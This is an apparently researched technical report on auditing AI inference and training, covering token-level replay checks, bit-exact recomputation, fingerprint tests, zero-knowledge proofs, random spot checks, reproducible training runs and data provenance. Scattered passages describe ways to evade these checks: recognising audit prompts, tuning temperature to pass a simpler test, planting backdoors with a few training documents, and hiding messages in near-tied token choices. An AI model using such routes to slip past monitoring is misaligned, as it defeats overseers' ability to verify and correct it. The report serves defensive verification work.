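Token-DiFR, the main method in Karvonen and colleagues' paper, lets an auditor check an answer from a provider, the company that runs the server. The method fixes the random draw and scores the existing answer against a reference implementation, a copy of the model and its software that the auditor trusts. Generating a second answer from the same prompt and comparing the two is less reliable, because honest providers' servers round numbers differently and one changed token can change the rest of the answer.

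1. The two agree on a specification, which covers the weights, the number format, the temperature, any filters on unlikely tokens, and the seed.
2. The provider generates the answer. For every token i in the vocabulary it computes s_i = z_i + T g_i, where z_i is the logit, T the temperature and g_i the seeded Gumbel noise described in the previous section. It picks the token with the largest total, which is always the one that SGLang's rule would pick.
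3. The auditor feeds the prompt and the provider's whole answer through the reference implementation in one pass and obtains the logits at every position. Each position builds on the provider's earlier tokens, so one mismatch does not spoil the rest. Processing text this way is typically three to five times as fast as generating it.
4. The auditor adds the same noise to these logits and finds the token v with the largest total. If the provider chose token c, the score at that position is

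score = min(s_v − s_c, Δ)

where Δ is a cap that stops a few extreme values from dominating. If the two tokens are the same, the score is zero.

5. The auditor averages the scores over many tokens and flags the provider if the average exceeds a threshold.

At a temperature of 1, the loan assistant might have logits of 2 for "approve" and 1 for "refuse". If the seed gives noise of 0.3 and 1.2, the totals are 2.3 and 2.2, and the auditor expects "approve". An answer of "refuse" would score 0.1, the gap between the totals, which rounding could explain. If the noise for "refuse" were −0.5 instead, its total would be 0.5 and the same answer would score 1.8. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, about one token in 1,000 scored above 0.15 and one in 10,000 above 1.9. When the team compressed the weights from 16 bits to 4, one token in 100 scored above 1.

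To set the threshold, the auditor runs the model honestly on trusted machines and sees how large the scores get. Karvonen and colleagues pooled runs on two types of GPU, on one GPU or four, and with different serving programs. Choosing which set-ups to include takes some judgement. On the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, an honest set-up using the HuggingFace program scored about as badly as a server that stored its KV cache in 8 bits. The team left that set-up out of its main results. That is defensible, but a provider who used HuggingFace in good faith might then fail the audit.

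### What Token-DiFR detects

In honest runs, over 98% of the provider's tokens matched the auditor's exactly. The paper measures detection by AUC, the probability that a batch of tokens from a faulty server scores higher than a batch from an honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested, 4-bit compression was detected with an AUC of 0.9993 using 300 tokens.

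An auditor who wants to avoid false accusations needs a stricter measure. The next table gives the AUC on the same model using only thresholds that flag less than 1% of honest batches.

| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit KV cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
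| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

Detecting a small fault takes many tokens because the faulty server still picks the right token over 95% of the time. The standard score did not detect the temperature change on this model, because honest runs on different GPUs already varied too much. When the auditor used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

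The shared seed also makes evasion harder. A simpler test, which needs no seed, measures how unlikely the provider's tokens are on average under the reference model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated this test by adjusting the temperature of a compressed model until the average matched the expected value, but Token-DiFR, which uses the seed, still detected the compression.

The auditor needs far fewer tokens if the provider also sends data from inside the model. In Activation-DiFR, the provider multiplies its activations by a random matrix to shrink them to a few numbers, which it sends with the answer. The auditor does the same with the reference model and measures the distance between the results. This detected 4-bit compression with an AUC above 0.999 using two tokens. However, matching activations show only that the right model has processed the text. A provider could write the answer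 with a cheaper model and then run the right one over it, though this would save little.

### Limits of the replay

At temperature zero the formula has no noise term, so an outsider can apply Token-DiFR to any open model without the provider's help. In November 2025 the team tested five commercial providers of Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's scores were close to those of the uncompressed model, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt template, which probably explains much of their divergence. A high score therefore shows that a provider is doing something differently, but not necessarily worse.

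To check outputs sampled above temperature zero, the provider has to accept a seed and disclose how it samples. If checks covered only temperature zero, a dishonest provider could use a cheaper model for all other requests. The team did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a server, in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them.

The auditor also needs the model's weights, which the bank's developer keeps secret. The developer could run the check itself or let an auditor run it on the developer's servers. Karvonen and colleagues point out in the 2026 conference version of *DiFR* that shared seeds make it possible to check any logged request later. If the bank had kept the seeds, an auditor in September could test the recommendations from March. But the method needs hundreds or thousands of tokens, so it would be better for checking March's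 recommendations as a whole than one applicant's.

*Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* (2026) tested Token-DiFR against an attacker who prepares weights that behave normally at full precision but maliciously once compressed. With a full-precision reference, Token-DiFR flagged honest 4-bit deployments as well as sabotaged ones, on three small models and two compression formats. With an honest 4-bit baseline, it flagged every sabotaged model and no honest one. A full-precision reference is therefore suitable when the provider promised full precision, but if the contract allows 4 bits, the auditor has to calibrate with 4-bit runs.

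### Repeating the computation bit for bit

Token-DiFR tolerates small rounding differences. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that an auditor need not accept any. Cankaya is concerned with opponents more determined than a careless vendor, such as a country that has agreed to limit its AI development but will cheat if it expects to get away with it. Any tolerance for rounding could, for example, let such an opponent hide messages in the choice between near-tied tokens or run unreported work on a monitored server.

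The batch-invariant kernels of the previous section remove the variation but slow the server down. Cankaya leaves the kernels alone and records the conditions under which they ran. In tests on various NVIDIA GPUs, ordinary versions of vLLM and HuggingFace gave identical bits whenever the following stayed the same:

- the GPU model
- the software versions
- the number format and kernels
- the number of GPUs sharing each layer
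- the batch size

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the provider need only record one extra number each time it runs the model. The words in other customers' requests made no difference, which suggests an auditor could fill the rest of the batch with dummy text. But the lengths of those requests may matter, because Qin and colleagues found a kernel that divides its work according to the longest text in the batch.

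Cankaya found one exception in some kernels for compressed weights, which add partial sums in whatever order the cores finish. No record can reproduce that order. In one compressed format, Qwen 3 8B gave varying results with one of vLLM's kernels and identical results with another. A provider that wants its answers to be checkable has to avoid such kernels.

The auditor does not need the same GPU either. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step on four NVIDIA GPUs: the L40, L40S, A100 and H100. GPUs compute some functions, such as exponentials, with built-in approximations that differ slightly from the standard result, so Cankaya tried every 32-bit input for the exponential and stored the outputs in a 4-gigabyte table. Most tests covered single layers of Qwen 3 4B, a small model, but one covered a full pass through all 36 layers. The program has to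 copy each kernel's order of addition, so it needs revising whenever an update changes that order.

A match to the last bit is strong evidence that the stated model, hardware and software produced the numbers. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because either a different model or a wrong batch size in the records can cause one. The size of the mismatch can help identify the cause. In Cankaya's tests, changing the number format had the largest effect and changing the batch size had one of the smallest.

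### Tests on outputs alone

An auditor without the weights or the records can still compare what comes out. Gao and colleagues' Model Equality Testing, as Karvonen and colleagues describe it, collects many answers from a trusted copy and many from the provider, and tests whether both sets could come from the same distribution. It uses a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

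Here x and x′ are answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are answers from the provider, and k measures how similar two answers are, based on how many positions have the same character or token. If the provider runs the same model, answers should be about as similar across the two sets as within each, and the result should be close to zero. Gao and colleagues found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models failed this test. Tests of this kind can miss subtle changes. Karvonen and colleagues note that a related method, which draws about 100 reference answers per prompt, could not reliably tell 8-bit models from uncompressed ones.

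*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses much shorter answers. Language models are bad at choosing randomly. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, a model gives some numbers more often than others, and these numbers differ between models. Bruckner put ten such requests (for a number, a colour, a city and so on) in four languages to 165 models, usually 30 times each, which took about 326,000 queries and cost $34.44. To check a provider, the auditor compares the distribution of its answers with that of a trusted service, using a distance that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

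With all 40 combinations of request and language, the test had an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning that at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, it rejects 7.3% of genuine models and accepts 7.3% of impostors. With eight combinations, or about 120 queries, the rate was 10.6%. If 100 out of 10,000 services used the wrong model, a test with a 7.3% error rate would flag about 93 of them along with 723 services using the right model, so only one flag in nine would be correct. The test is therefore a cheap way to choose which services to investigate further.

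Bruckner also found that in 10 of 34 comparisons between providers of the same model, the answers differed more than answers from different models typically do. Some of those providers may have altered the model, or the fingerprint may be more sensitive to serving software than one would expect from the error rates. The test also excludes models that always reason before they answer, because their first visible token depends on hidden text.

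Output tests can do more if the provider helps prepare them. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the auditor assigns each model a secret set of tokens before launch. A small add-on makes the model use those tokens more often in the reasoning summary that some services display beside an answer, and the auditor later counts them. The test covers only the summary, since the provider could use a different model to write the answer.

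### Proofs that keep the weights secret

A provider can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince an auditor that a computation was correct without revealing the model's weights. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, runs the model, and produces a proof that the committed weights turn the given input into the given output. The auditor can check this proof with far less computation than rerunning the model would take, and doesn't have to rely on statistics or the provider's honesty.

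These proofs are very slow to produce. Karvonen and colleagues cite ZKTorch, which needed about 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) per token for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. Another system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through the 13-billion-parameter version and 986 seconds to generate commitments. At zkLLM's rate, a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days to prove, plus 23 days for commitments. This estimate may be pessimistic, because it assumes a new proof and new commitments for every token, although the weights do not change between tokens. The figures also come from 2024 and 2025, and Cankaya notes significant progress in speed. Even so, a bank could not wait hours for a proof of each recommendation.

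The proofs also require a deterministic computation. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) explains that existing systems therefore restrict the model to whole-number arithmetic, which runs inefficiently on GPUs. A trusted execution environment, a protected mode of the chip that can certify which program it ran, adds less overhead. Guo and colleagues put it at about 20% on an NVIDIA H100. But this mode exists only on certain NVIDIA GPUs, and the auditor has to trust the hardware.

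### Random spot checks

Guo and colleagues' own method makes proofs practical by requiring them for only a few requests. The provider first publishes a commitment to the full-precision model. While answering, it also commits to the logits behind each token. The auditor sends queries as an ordinary customer would, then demands proofs for the answers after receiving them. Each proof shows how far the committed logits are from those the full-precision model would have given for the same tokens. Rounding produces small, stable distances, while a cheaper model produces larger ones and lower precision makes them vary more.

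The auditor never sees the weights, which suits the bank's developer. The method can also detect when a provider charges for hidden reasoning tokens it never generated, even though this overcharging leaves no trace in the answer. Guo and colleagues report that the method reduces throughput by about 1%.

How many checks are enough depends on how often things go wrong. If a fraction f of requests are faulty and the auditor checks n of them at random, the probability of finding at least one faulty request is

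1 − (1 − f)^n

With f at 1% and n at 300, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95%. The probability doesn't depend on the provider's total traffic, so 300 checks are as effective for a service with a billion requests a day as for one with 100,000. Rarer faults need more checks, about 3,000 if one request in 1,000 is faulty. When Anthropic's routing bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 300 random checks would have had a 91% chance of including at least one affected request.

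The formula assumes that a check always exposes a faulty request. If it does so only with probability d, f becomes f × d. In Guo and colleagues' example, a provider cheats on 10% of requests and checking a faulty request has a 1% chance of exposing it, so the auditor again needs about 3,000 checks. The method must also never flag an honest answer. With a false alarm rate of 1%, 300 checks of an honest provider would produce about three false accusations.

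The checks have to be independent as well. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so if a customer's first request went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. An auditor who sent all 300 queries in one conversation might have seen no faults or almost only faults. Even 300 independent checks without a fault show only that the fault rate is probably below 1%, not that the server handled a particular applicant's request correctly.

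Most importantly, the provider must not be able to tell which requests the auditor will check. A provider that recognised test prompts could send them to the right model and everything else to a cheaper one, and no number of checks would reveal the substitution. Guo and colleagues assume that audit queries look like ordinary ones. An auditor could rely less on this assumption by choosing which of the bank's real requests to check after the developer has answered them, provided that the developer has already committed to its logits or the bank has logged the seeds.

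### Choosing a method

All these methods check only what runs on the model's server. In April 2026 Anthropic finished fixing another set of faults that had made Claude's responses worse for some users. Its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in products built on the model, while the servers that ran it were unaffected. A check on the model would have passed throughout. The bank could likewise get different recommendations from the right model by changing its page of instructions, so the auditor has to check those instructions separately.

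Without the developer's help, the bank's auditor can only test outputs. If the developer cooperates but keeps its weights secret, IMMACULATE is the most practical option. An auditor working on the developer's servers could instead use Token-DiFR or bit-exact recomputation.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | What a pass supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moonshot's benchmark tests | Queries, official scores | About 15 hours on 16 GPUs | The server performs about as well as the official one |
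| Model Equality Testing | Queries, answers from a trusted copy | Many answers from each | The outputs are statistically consistent with the model |
| Single-token fingerprints | Queries, a trusted service to compare with | About 120 one-word answers | The model is probably the right one (10.6% error rate) |
| Token-DiFR | Weights; above temperature zero, also the seed and sampling method | One pass over hundreds to thousands of tokens | A batch of answers fits the stated model and settings, within rounding |
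| Bit-exact recomputation | Weights, inputs, full record of hardware, software and batch size | One recorded number per pass, plus the auditor's recomputation | The stated set-up produced this particular result |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Commitment to the weights, a proof for each answer | Minutes or more per token in the systems cited | The committed weights produced this particular result |
| IMMACULATE | Commitments to weights and logits, proofs for audited requests | About 1% of throughput | Departures from the committed model are rare, if the provider cannot recognise the checks |

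## Replaying and checking a training run

The bank's auditor can find out which model is running by checking the server, but not how the developer produced it. Suppose the developer hands over the weights, the training data and the training program, and claims that the program produced the weights from that data. The auditor could run the training again and compare hashes of the weights, but on ordinary software and hardware the hashes will probably differ even if the developer is telling the truth.

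Training starts from random weights and proceeds in steps. In each step the program takes a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicts it (the loss), and computes gradients. An optimiser then uses the gradients to adjust the weights slightly. It also keeps running averages of past gradients, called the optimiser state. If θ_i stands for the weights before step i, s_i for the optimiser state and d_i for the batch, the program f computes

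(θ_{i+1}, s_{i+1}) = f(θ_i, s_i, d_i)

A saved copy of the weights and optimiser state is called a checkpoint.

When a model answers a question, most rounding differences disappear when the program picks a token, but in training they change the weights that the next step starts from. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), trained an image classifier on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software, the same seed and every deterministic setting switched on. Its accuracy was 89.9%, 90.2% or 90.7%, depending on the GPU.

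An honest rerun therefore gives a similar model with different weights, and similarity is only weak evidence that the developer trained on the published data alone. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that a few documents are enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. A developer could train the loan assistant on the published data plus a few unpublished documents that teach it to approve any application containing a certain phrase. An auditor who retrained on the published data would get different weights, but would expect that anyway because of rounding.

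### What has to stay fixed

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists what determines a model's weights: the training code, the data, the settings, the random numbers drawn, the software versions and the hardware. Even someone who has all of these must control four things to repeat a run exactly.

- **Data order.** Each step starts from the weights that the last one left, so the same documents in another order give another model. Ordinary data-loading programs change the order when the number of GPUs changes.
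- **Random choices.** The program draws random numbers to set the starting weights and shuffle the data. The same seed gives different numbers on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU, because each has its own generator.
- **Order of additions.** Different chips group long sums differently, and so round them differently.
- **Communication between machines.** A large run splits each batch among many GPUs, which then add their gradients together. NVIDIA's standard software for this chooses the order of addition partly according to how many GPUs there are and how they are connected.

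### From saved checkpoints to a search for the disputed step

Jia and colleagues proposed Proof-of-Learning in 2021. As *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the trainer saves checkpoints during the run and records which data it used between them. A verifier then reruns some of these stretches and compares the results with the saved checkpoints, allowing for rounding. Researchers later showed that forged records could satisfy early schemes of this kind with less computation than honest training requires.

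Proof-of-Training-Data, which Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed in 2023, relies on models briefly doing better on text they have just seen. If a checkpoint shows this effect on the documents the trainer claims to have used, that supports the claim but does not show that the trainer used nothing else. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) found in its own tests that the method could not reliably detect added data.

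The scheme that Srivastava and colleagues published in 2024 requires an exact match. If an auditor suspects the trainer, the auditor repeats the entire run, and each party arranges the hashes of its checkpoints in a Merkle tree. If the values at the top of the two trees match, the trainer passes. If they differ, the two parties work down the trees to find the first step on which they disagree.

In a run of 1,024 steps, for example, the trainer might secretly add documents at step 700. Each comparison uses one hash that covers all the checkpoints in the range.

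| Comparison | Steps covered by the hash | Do the hashes match? | Where the first disagreement must be |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1–512 | Yes | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 513–768 | No | 513–768 |
| 3 | 513–640 | Yes | 641–768 |
| 4 | 641–704 | No | 641–704 |
| 5 | 641–672 | Yes | 673–704 |
| 6 | 673–688 | Yes | 689–704 |
| 7 | 689–696 | Yes | 697–704 |
| 8 | 697–700 | No | 697–700 |
| 9 | 697–698 | Yes | 699–700 |
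| 10 | 699 | Yes | 700 |

Each comparison halves the range, so 1,024 steps take 10 comparisons and a million would take 20. A judge with little computing power can then start from the checkpoint after step 699, which both parties accept, and rerun only step 700. This also protects the trainer against false accusations. A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash in time fails the audit.

With the search, settling the dispute takes little compute, but the auditor must first do a full training run. The auditor's GPUs must also produce exactly the same numbers as the trainer's, or a rounding difference will make an honest trainer appear to have cheated. Srivastava and colleagues calculate with extra digits and round after each operation, which removes most differences.

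A few results remain near the boundary between rounding up and rounding down. Suppose both parties round to whole numbers, and the trainer's GPU gives 2.4999 while the auditor's gives 2.5001. The trainer would get 2 and the auditor 3. To prevent this, the trainer records that it rounded down, and the auditor does the same. Copying every decision would create new mismatches, though. If the two GPUs give 2.0001 and 1.9999, both should round to 2, but an auditor who copied "down" would get 1. The trainer therefore records a decision only when the result is far enough from a whole number. With this method, three types of GPU produced identical weights for models with 23 million and 117 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards.

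### OPEN-1B

In September 2026 the company Gensyn released OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters. Gensyn aimed to let anyone check any step of the model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The company has a commercial interest in the result. Srivastava and colleagues list Gensyn among the services that train models for clients, and describe its business as a network of many untrusted GPUs.

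Gensyn wrote RepOps, a library of mathematical operations that produces bit-for-bit identical results on CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. RepOps, a new data loader and new communication routines together address each source of variation as follows.

| Source of variation | What Gensyn did |
| --- | --- |
| Data order | The seed determines a single stream of text, whatever the number of GPUs |
| Random numbers | The program computes the i-th random number directly from the seed and i |
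| Order of additions | Every chip adds in the same order |
| Multiplying and then adding | Some chips round once and others twice; all now round twice |
| Numbers extremely close to zero | Apple GPUs treat them as zero, so every other chip now does too |
| Sums across GPUs | Gradients combine in a fixed order, first within each machine and then between machines |
| Averages | Chips round division differently, so the program multiplies by a precomputed fraction instead |

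The data loader uses the seed to choose and shuffle documents, then joins them and cuts the text into windows of 4,097 tokens. It then divides the windows among the GPUs. With R GPUs, window m goes to the GPU whose number is the remainder when m is divided by R. Window 60 goes to GPU 12 if there are 48 GPUs and to GPU 4 if there are eight, but it contains the same text and belongs to the same step in both cases.

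Gensyn trained the model on 48 H100 GPUs in six machines. Each machine adds up the gradients of its eight GPUs in numerical order. If the totals for the six machines are m_0 to m_5, they combine as

((m_0 + m_1) + (m_2 + m_3)) + (m_4 + m_5)

An auditor can follow the same order on one computer. For most of the run, each step consisted of 288 small batches, six for each GPU. The auditor's computer processes them one after another, adds the gradients in the cluster's order, updates the weights and compares the hash with the one that Gensyn published for that step.

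Besides the final weights and these hashes, Gensyn released the whole pretraining dataset, checkpoints at every 100th step, the training code and the audit program, which runs on laptops as well as servers. Donaghy and colleagues do not report how long a replay takes, but their speed figures imply that one H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step. An ordinary computer would need longer, and an auditor checking a step between two checkpoints presumably also has to replay the steps between the earlier checkpoint and that one. One H100 would take more than two years to repeat the full run of 80,957 steps, so Gensyn proposes that many volunteers each check some of the steps until every step has been checked.

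The share of steps checked matters because a dishonest trainer may need to tamper with very few. If one step were false and volunteers had checked 1,000 at random, they would have had about a 1% chance of finding it. The later steps would all replay correctly, because they were computed correctly from the weights the false step produced.

The next table compares training speeds on the six machines.

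| Set-up | Tokens per second | Times slower than standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard software (PyTorch), 16-bit | 1,136,000 | 1 |
| Reproducible, 16-bit | 129,100 | 8.8 |
| Reproducible, mostly 8-bit | 217,500 | 5.2 |
| Reproducible, mostly 8-bit, hashing every step (as in the real run) | 169,400 | 6.7 |

Donaghy and colleagues estimate that reproducible training takes about five times as long as standard training. This excludes hashing, which an audit requires and which took about six seconds per step. They hope to remove most of this delay by computing the hashes on the GPUs. The estimate also compares reproducible training in 8-bit arithmetic with standard training in 16-bit. At equal precision, the slowdown was 8.8 times on six machines and 12.2 times on one. It was smaller on six machines because the standard software lost more of its speed to the cluster's slow network, so a faster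 network would probably increase it.

The slowdown also limited how much data Gensyn could use to train the model. OPEN-1B was trained on 400 billion tokens in 27.8 days, while OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size, was trained on 4 trillion. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on ten standard tests, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2. It scored 30.0 against 50.1 on a trivia test and 48.6 against 67.5 on a test of everyday reasoning, though it was ahead on two of the ten. Less training data probably explains much of the gap, but the 8-bit arithmetic may have contributed. Over the run, the loss drifted about 0.2 away from that of a 16-bit version trained on the same data in the same order.

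A complete set of successful replays would prove that the published data and code produced the weights. It would rule out undisclosed documents, but it would not expose a backdoor hidden among the 332 million published ones, because training on them would replay correctly. The auditor also depends on the RepOps library, which Donaghy and colleagues say they provide but call proprietary. If auditors cannot inspect or rewrite the library, a fault in it would affect both the original run and the replay.

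### Fingerprints and occasional reruns

Liu and Sharma's Training Witnesses, also from September 2026, moves most of the checking to the trainer's own machines. During training, a supplied program writes a signed record of every step. Each entry contains short fingerprints of the data and of the weights and optimiser state before and after the step. The program also repeats randomly chosen steps and checks that the stated training procedure gives the recorded results. The random choice depends on a hash of what the trainer has already recorded, so the trainer cannot cheat only on steps it knows will go unchecked.

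Hashing all the weights at every step would be slow, so the program multiplies each weight matrix θ by a fixed random matrix Q with far fewer columns and hashes the product θQ. To alter the weights without changing the hash, a cheat must add a matrix Δ for which ΔQ = 0. If Q has l columns, any row the cheat alters must almost certainly change in at least l + 1 places. The program also records a few individual weights, and comparing these makes it easier to catch changes to that many entries.

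The record also allows an auditor to ask whether a given text was in the training data. The program computes a number for every run of L consecutive tokens t_1 to t_L:

H = (t_1 a^(L−1) + t_2 a^(L−2) + … + t_L) mod p

Here a is a fixed number, p is a large prime, and "mod p" means the remainder after division by p. With a = 10, p = 97 and three tokens numbered 5, 2 and 7, H is the remainder of 527, which is 42. If the next token is 4, the next run is 2, 7, 4, and its H is 80. The program can compute this value from the previous one by removing the 5 and adding the 4, so it can cover long texts quickly.

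The bank's auditor could compute these numbers for a file of old lending decisions and look for them in the record. A match would indicate that the developer used the file. If the record is complete and contains no match, the developer did not use that exact text, but it could have used a reworded copy, which would have different numbers. When the developer publishes only the weights and keeps the data secret, Liu and Sharma claim protection against adding undeclared data, but not against falsely claiming that data was excluded.

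They tested the system on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. With 1% of steps checked, training the largest model took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. This is far less overhead than OPEN-1B's, but the measurements covered only 100 million tokens, a four-thousandth of OPEN-1B's training, on two GPUs. An auditor can check the finished record on a single processor core.

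In tests where tampering was spread evenly over the run, detection was nearly certain at the levels of tampering that earlier research had found effective. By the spot-check formula, checking 1% of steps gives a 95% chance of catching tampering in 300 steps, but only a 1% chance of catching it in a single step. Liu and Sharma also assume that the trainer cannot copy, forge or alter the checking program, which is scrambled to make this difficult. This is a strong assumption about a wealthy developer, because the trainer controls the machine the program runs on. Their formal proofs allow for a cryptographic alternative, but Liu and Sharma chose scrambling for speed.

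*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a case closer to the bank's, in which a customer pays a provider to train an existing model further on the customer's data. Before the work starts, honest runs on different GPUs show how much rounding makes the gradients vary. Afterwards, a committee reruns randomly chosen stretches of the training and rejects the work if the gradients differ by more than that. The computing overhead was 14.3%, and the system stopped every attack the team tried, including one designed to stay within the allowed difference. It covers only tampering that shows up in the gradients and doesn't cover attacks on the optimiser state.

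SciCheck, which Nguyen and colleagues published in November 2026, shows why a verifier has to repeat some of the computation. Its first check compares gradient statistics with those from the verifier's own training run. Its second reruns 10 randomly chosen stretches of 50 steps each. In tests on models of 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, the two checks together caught every run in which the trainer had tampered with gradients or corrupted the training data. When the trainer had skipped part of the run and filled the gap with copied statistics, the first check was almost useless, because the copies looked like statistics from honest training.

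The reruns did better, but they missed 31% to 49% of runs in which the trainer had skipped a tenth of the work. With ten reruns, 0.9^10, or 35%, would go undetected by chance alone. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that 29 reruns would reduce this to 5%. Loose tolerances were also a problem. In one case, a partly invented stretch of training passed because honest results on that model varied so much. The whole procedure takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as retraining the model, mainly because the verifier has to do a full run for comparison. The team did not implement the public ledger that is supposed to stop trainers from changing their records.

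### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A trainer could in principle use the zero-knowledge proofs described in the previous section to prove that each step was correct without revealing the data or the weights. Training is harder to prove than answering because the proof must also cover the gradients and the optimiser. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 22 minutes to prove one step of training an image classifier on 16 pictures. At that rate, proving as many steps as OPEN-1B's run had would take more than three years, and each step would cover far less data than OPEN-1B's did. Liu and Sharma cite a faster system, zkDL, which takes less than a second per step for a model of 10 million parameters.

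Fine-tuning, or training an existing model a little further, can be easier to prove if it changes only a small set of added weights. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) report that proving each step took 17 to 31 seconds and checking the final proof took less than a fifth of a second. These figures need independent confirmation, because the paper also contains long passages on Wi-Fi sensing and radio tags that have little to do with its subject.

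### Reproducible builds for models

Software developers have faced a similar problem, because users who receive a program in machine code cannot easily tell whether it came from the published source code. Projects such as Debian, a free operating system, therefore work towards reproducible builds, in which anyone who starts from the same source and tools gets the same program, bit for bit. In June 2026 Hatta proposed extending the idea to AI models and set out seven requirements.

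1. The developer lists every input in machine-readable form, including the exact training data, the settings and the starting weights or seed.
2. The same inputs give the same weights, or weights within a stated tolerance that a stated test can confirm.
3. The developer names the hardware and software versions needed, or supplies software that removes the differences between machines.
4. Independent bodies rerun the training, or at least the finished model, and publish hashes of the results.
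5. A system that modifies itself keeps a signed log of every change to its code, data and weights.
6. Those changes leave the system as reproducible as before.
7. The whole regime is affordable.

Hatta goes further than the Open Source AI Definition of October 2024, which requires enough information about the data to build a "substantially equivalent" system. Training on an equivalent dataset would not give identical weights, so it could not confirm where the published weights came from. OPEN-1B seems to satisfy Hatta's first three requirements, and its volunteers could meet the fourth. Hatta calls the sixth an open research problem, and it is unclear how anyone could enforce it on a system that can rewrite its own training code.

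### Larger, secret and partly reinforcement learning

Hatta concedes that full reproducibility is unrealistic for trillion-parameter models at 2026 prices, and suggests starting with small models and letting outsiders rebuild samples of larger runs. Judging by Gensyn's speed figures, training OPEN-1B took roughly 4.5 × 10^21 computing operations. The threshold in Illinois's audit law is 10^26, more than 20,000 times as many. A developer is unlikely to accept a sixfold slowdown at that scale, and a frontier model would not fit on a volunteer's computer.

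An auditor working at the developer's data centre would not need results to match on every kind of chip. As Donaghy and colleagues note, common training software already has settings that reproduce results exactly on the same machine. The developer could publish a hash of every checkpoint, let the auditor pick steps at random afterwards, and rerun them on the same type of hardware. This would probably cost less than OPEN-1B's approach, though none of these teams tested it on a frontier run. Such a sample could show that most of the run was carried out as reported, but would probably miss tampering confined to a few steps.

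On-site replay would also let the developer keep its data and methods from the public, but the auditor would need access to both. A zero-knowledge proof would hide them from the auditor too. Liu and Sharma cite *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026), but describe it as a formal sketch that relies on dedicated hardware.

Reinforcement learning, which developers use after pretraining, adds a different difficulty because the run produces its own training data. The model writes answers or carries out tasks, a program or another model scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. To repeat a step exactly, an auditor has to reproduce the model's answers, the scores, and the responses of any tools or websites the model used. Hatta reports that the developers of SGLang and a project called slime have made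 reinforcement learning fully reproducible by extending the deterministic methods for generating answers. Those methods reproduce the model's answers, but a website the model used may have changed by the time of the audit.

A developer could instead save the answers, tool responses and scores, and treat them as ordinary training data. An auditor could then replay the weight updates from the saved files and use a method such as Token-DiFR to check that the model at that stage would have written those answers. The scores would need a separate check, because a trainer who altered them could change what the model learned even though every weight update still replayed correctly.

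## Tracing the data a model was trained on

Replaying a training run can show that a developer trained on particular files, but not who wrote the text, how the developer obtained it, or on what terms. The bank's auditor needs this history, called provenance, to find out whose lending decisions the model learned from.

### What a provenance record holds

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, adopted a general format for such records in 2013. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An activity takes place over time and uses or generates entities. An agent, such as a person, company or program, bears some responsibility for an activity or entity. A record links them with statements such as "the dataset was generated by the filtering" and "the filtering was associated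 with this company".

An entity's fixed aspects matter because things change. In one of Moreau and Missier's examples, a car in Boston and the same car after a drive to Cambridge are two entities. A web page becomes a different entity when its owner edits it, so the record needs a date and a hash of the saved copy as well as the address.

Suppose a financial adviser publishes a page about how lenders treat self-employed applicants, and the page ends up in the training data of the model behind the loan assistant.

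| Activity | Uses | Generates | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crawling | The page as it stood on March 3 | A saved copy with address, date and hash | An organisation that crawls the web |
| Filtering | The saved copy | Plain text, if the page passes tests of language and quality | The compiler of a public dataset |
| Deduplication | That text and two near-copies from other sites | One surviving copy | The same compiler |
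| Mixing | The surviving copy and other datasets | A shuffled file of tokens | The model's developer |
| Training | The token file, starting weights and program | The model's weights | The model's developer |

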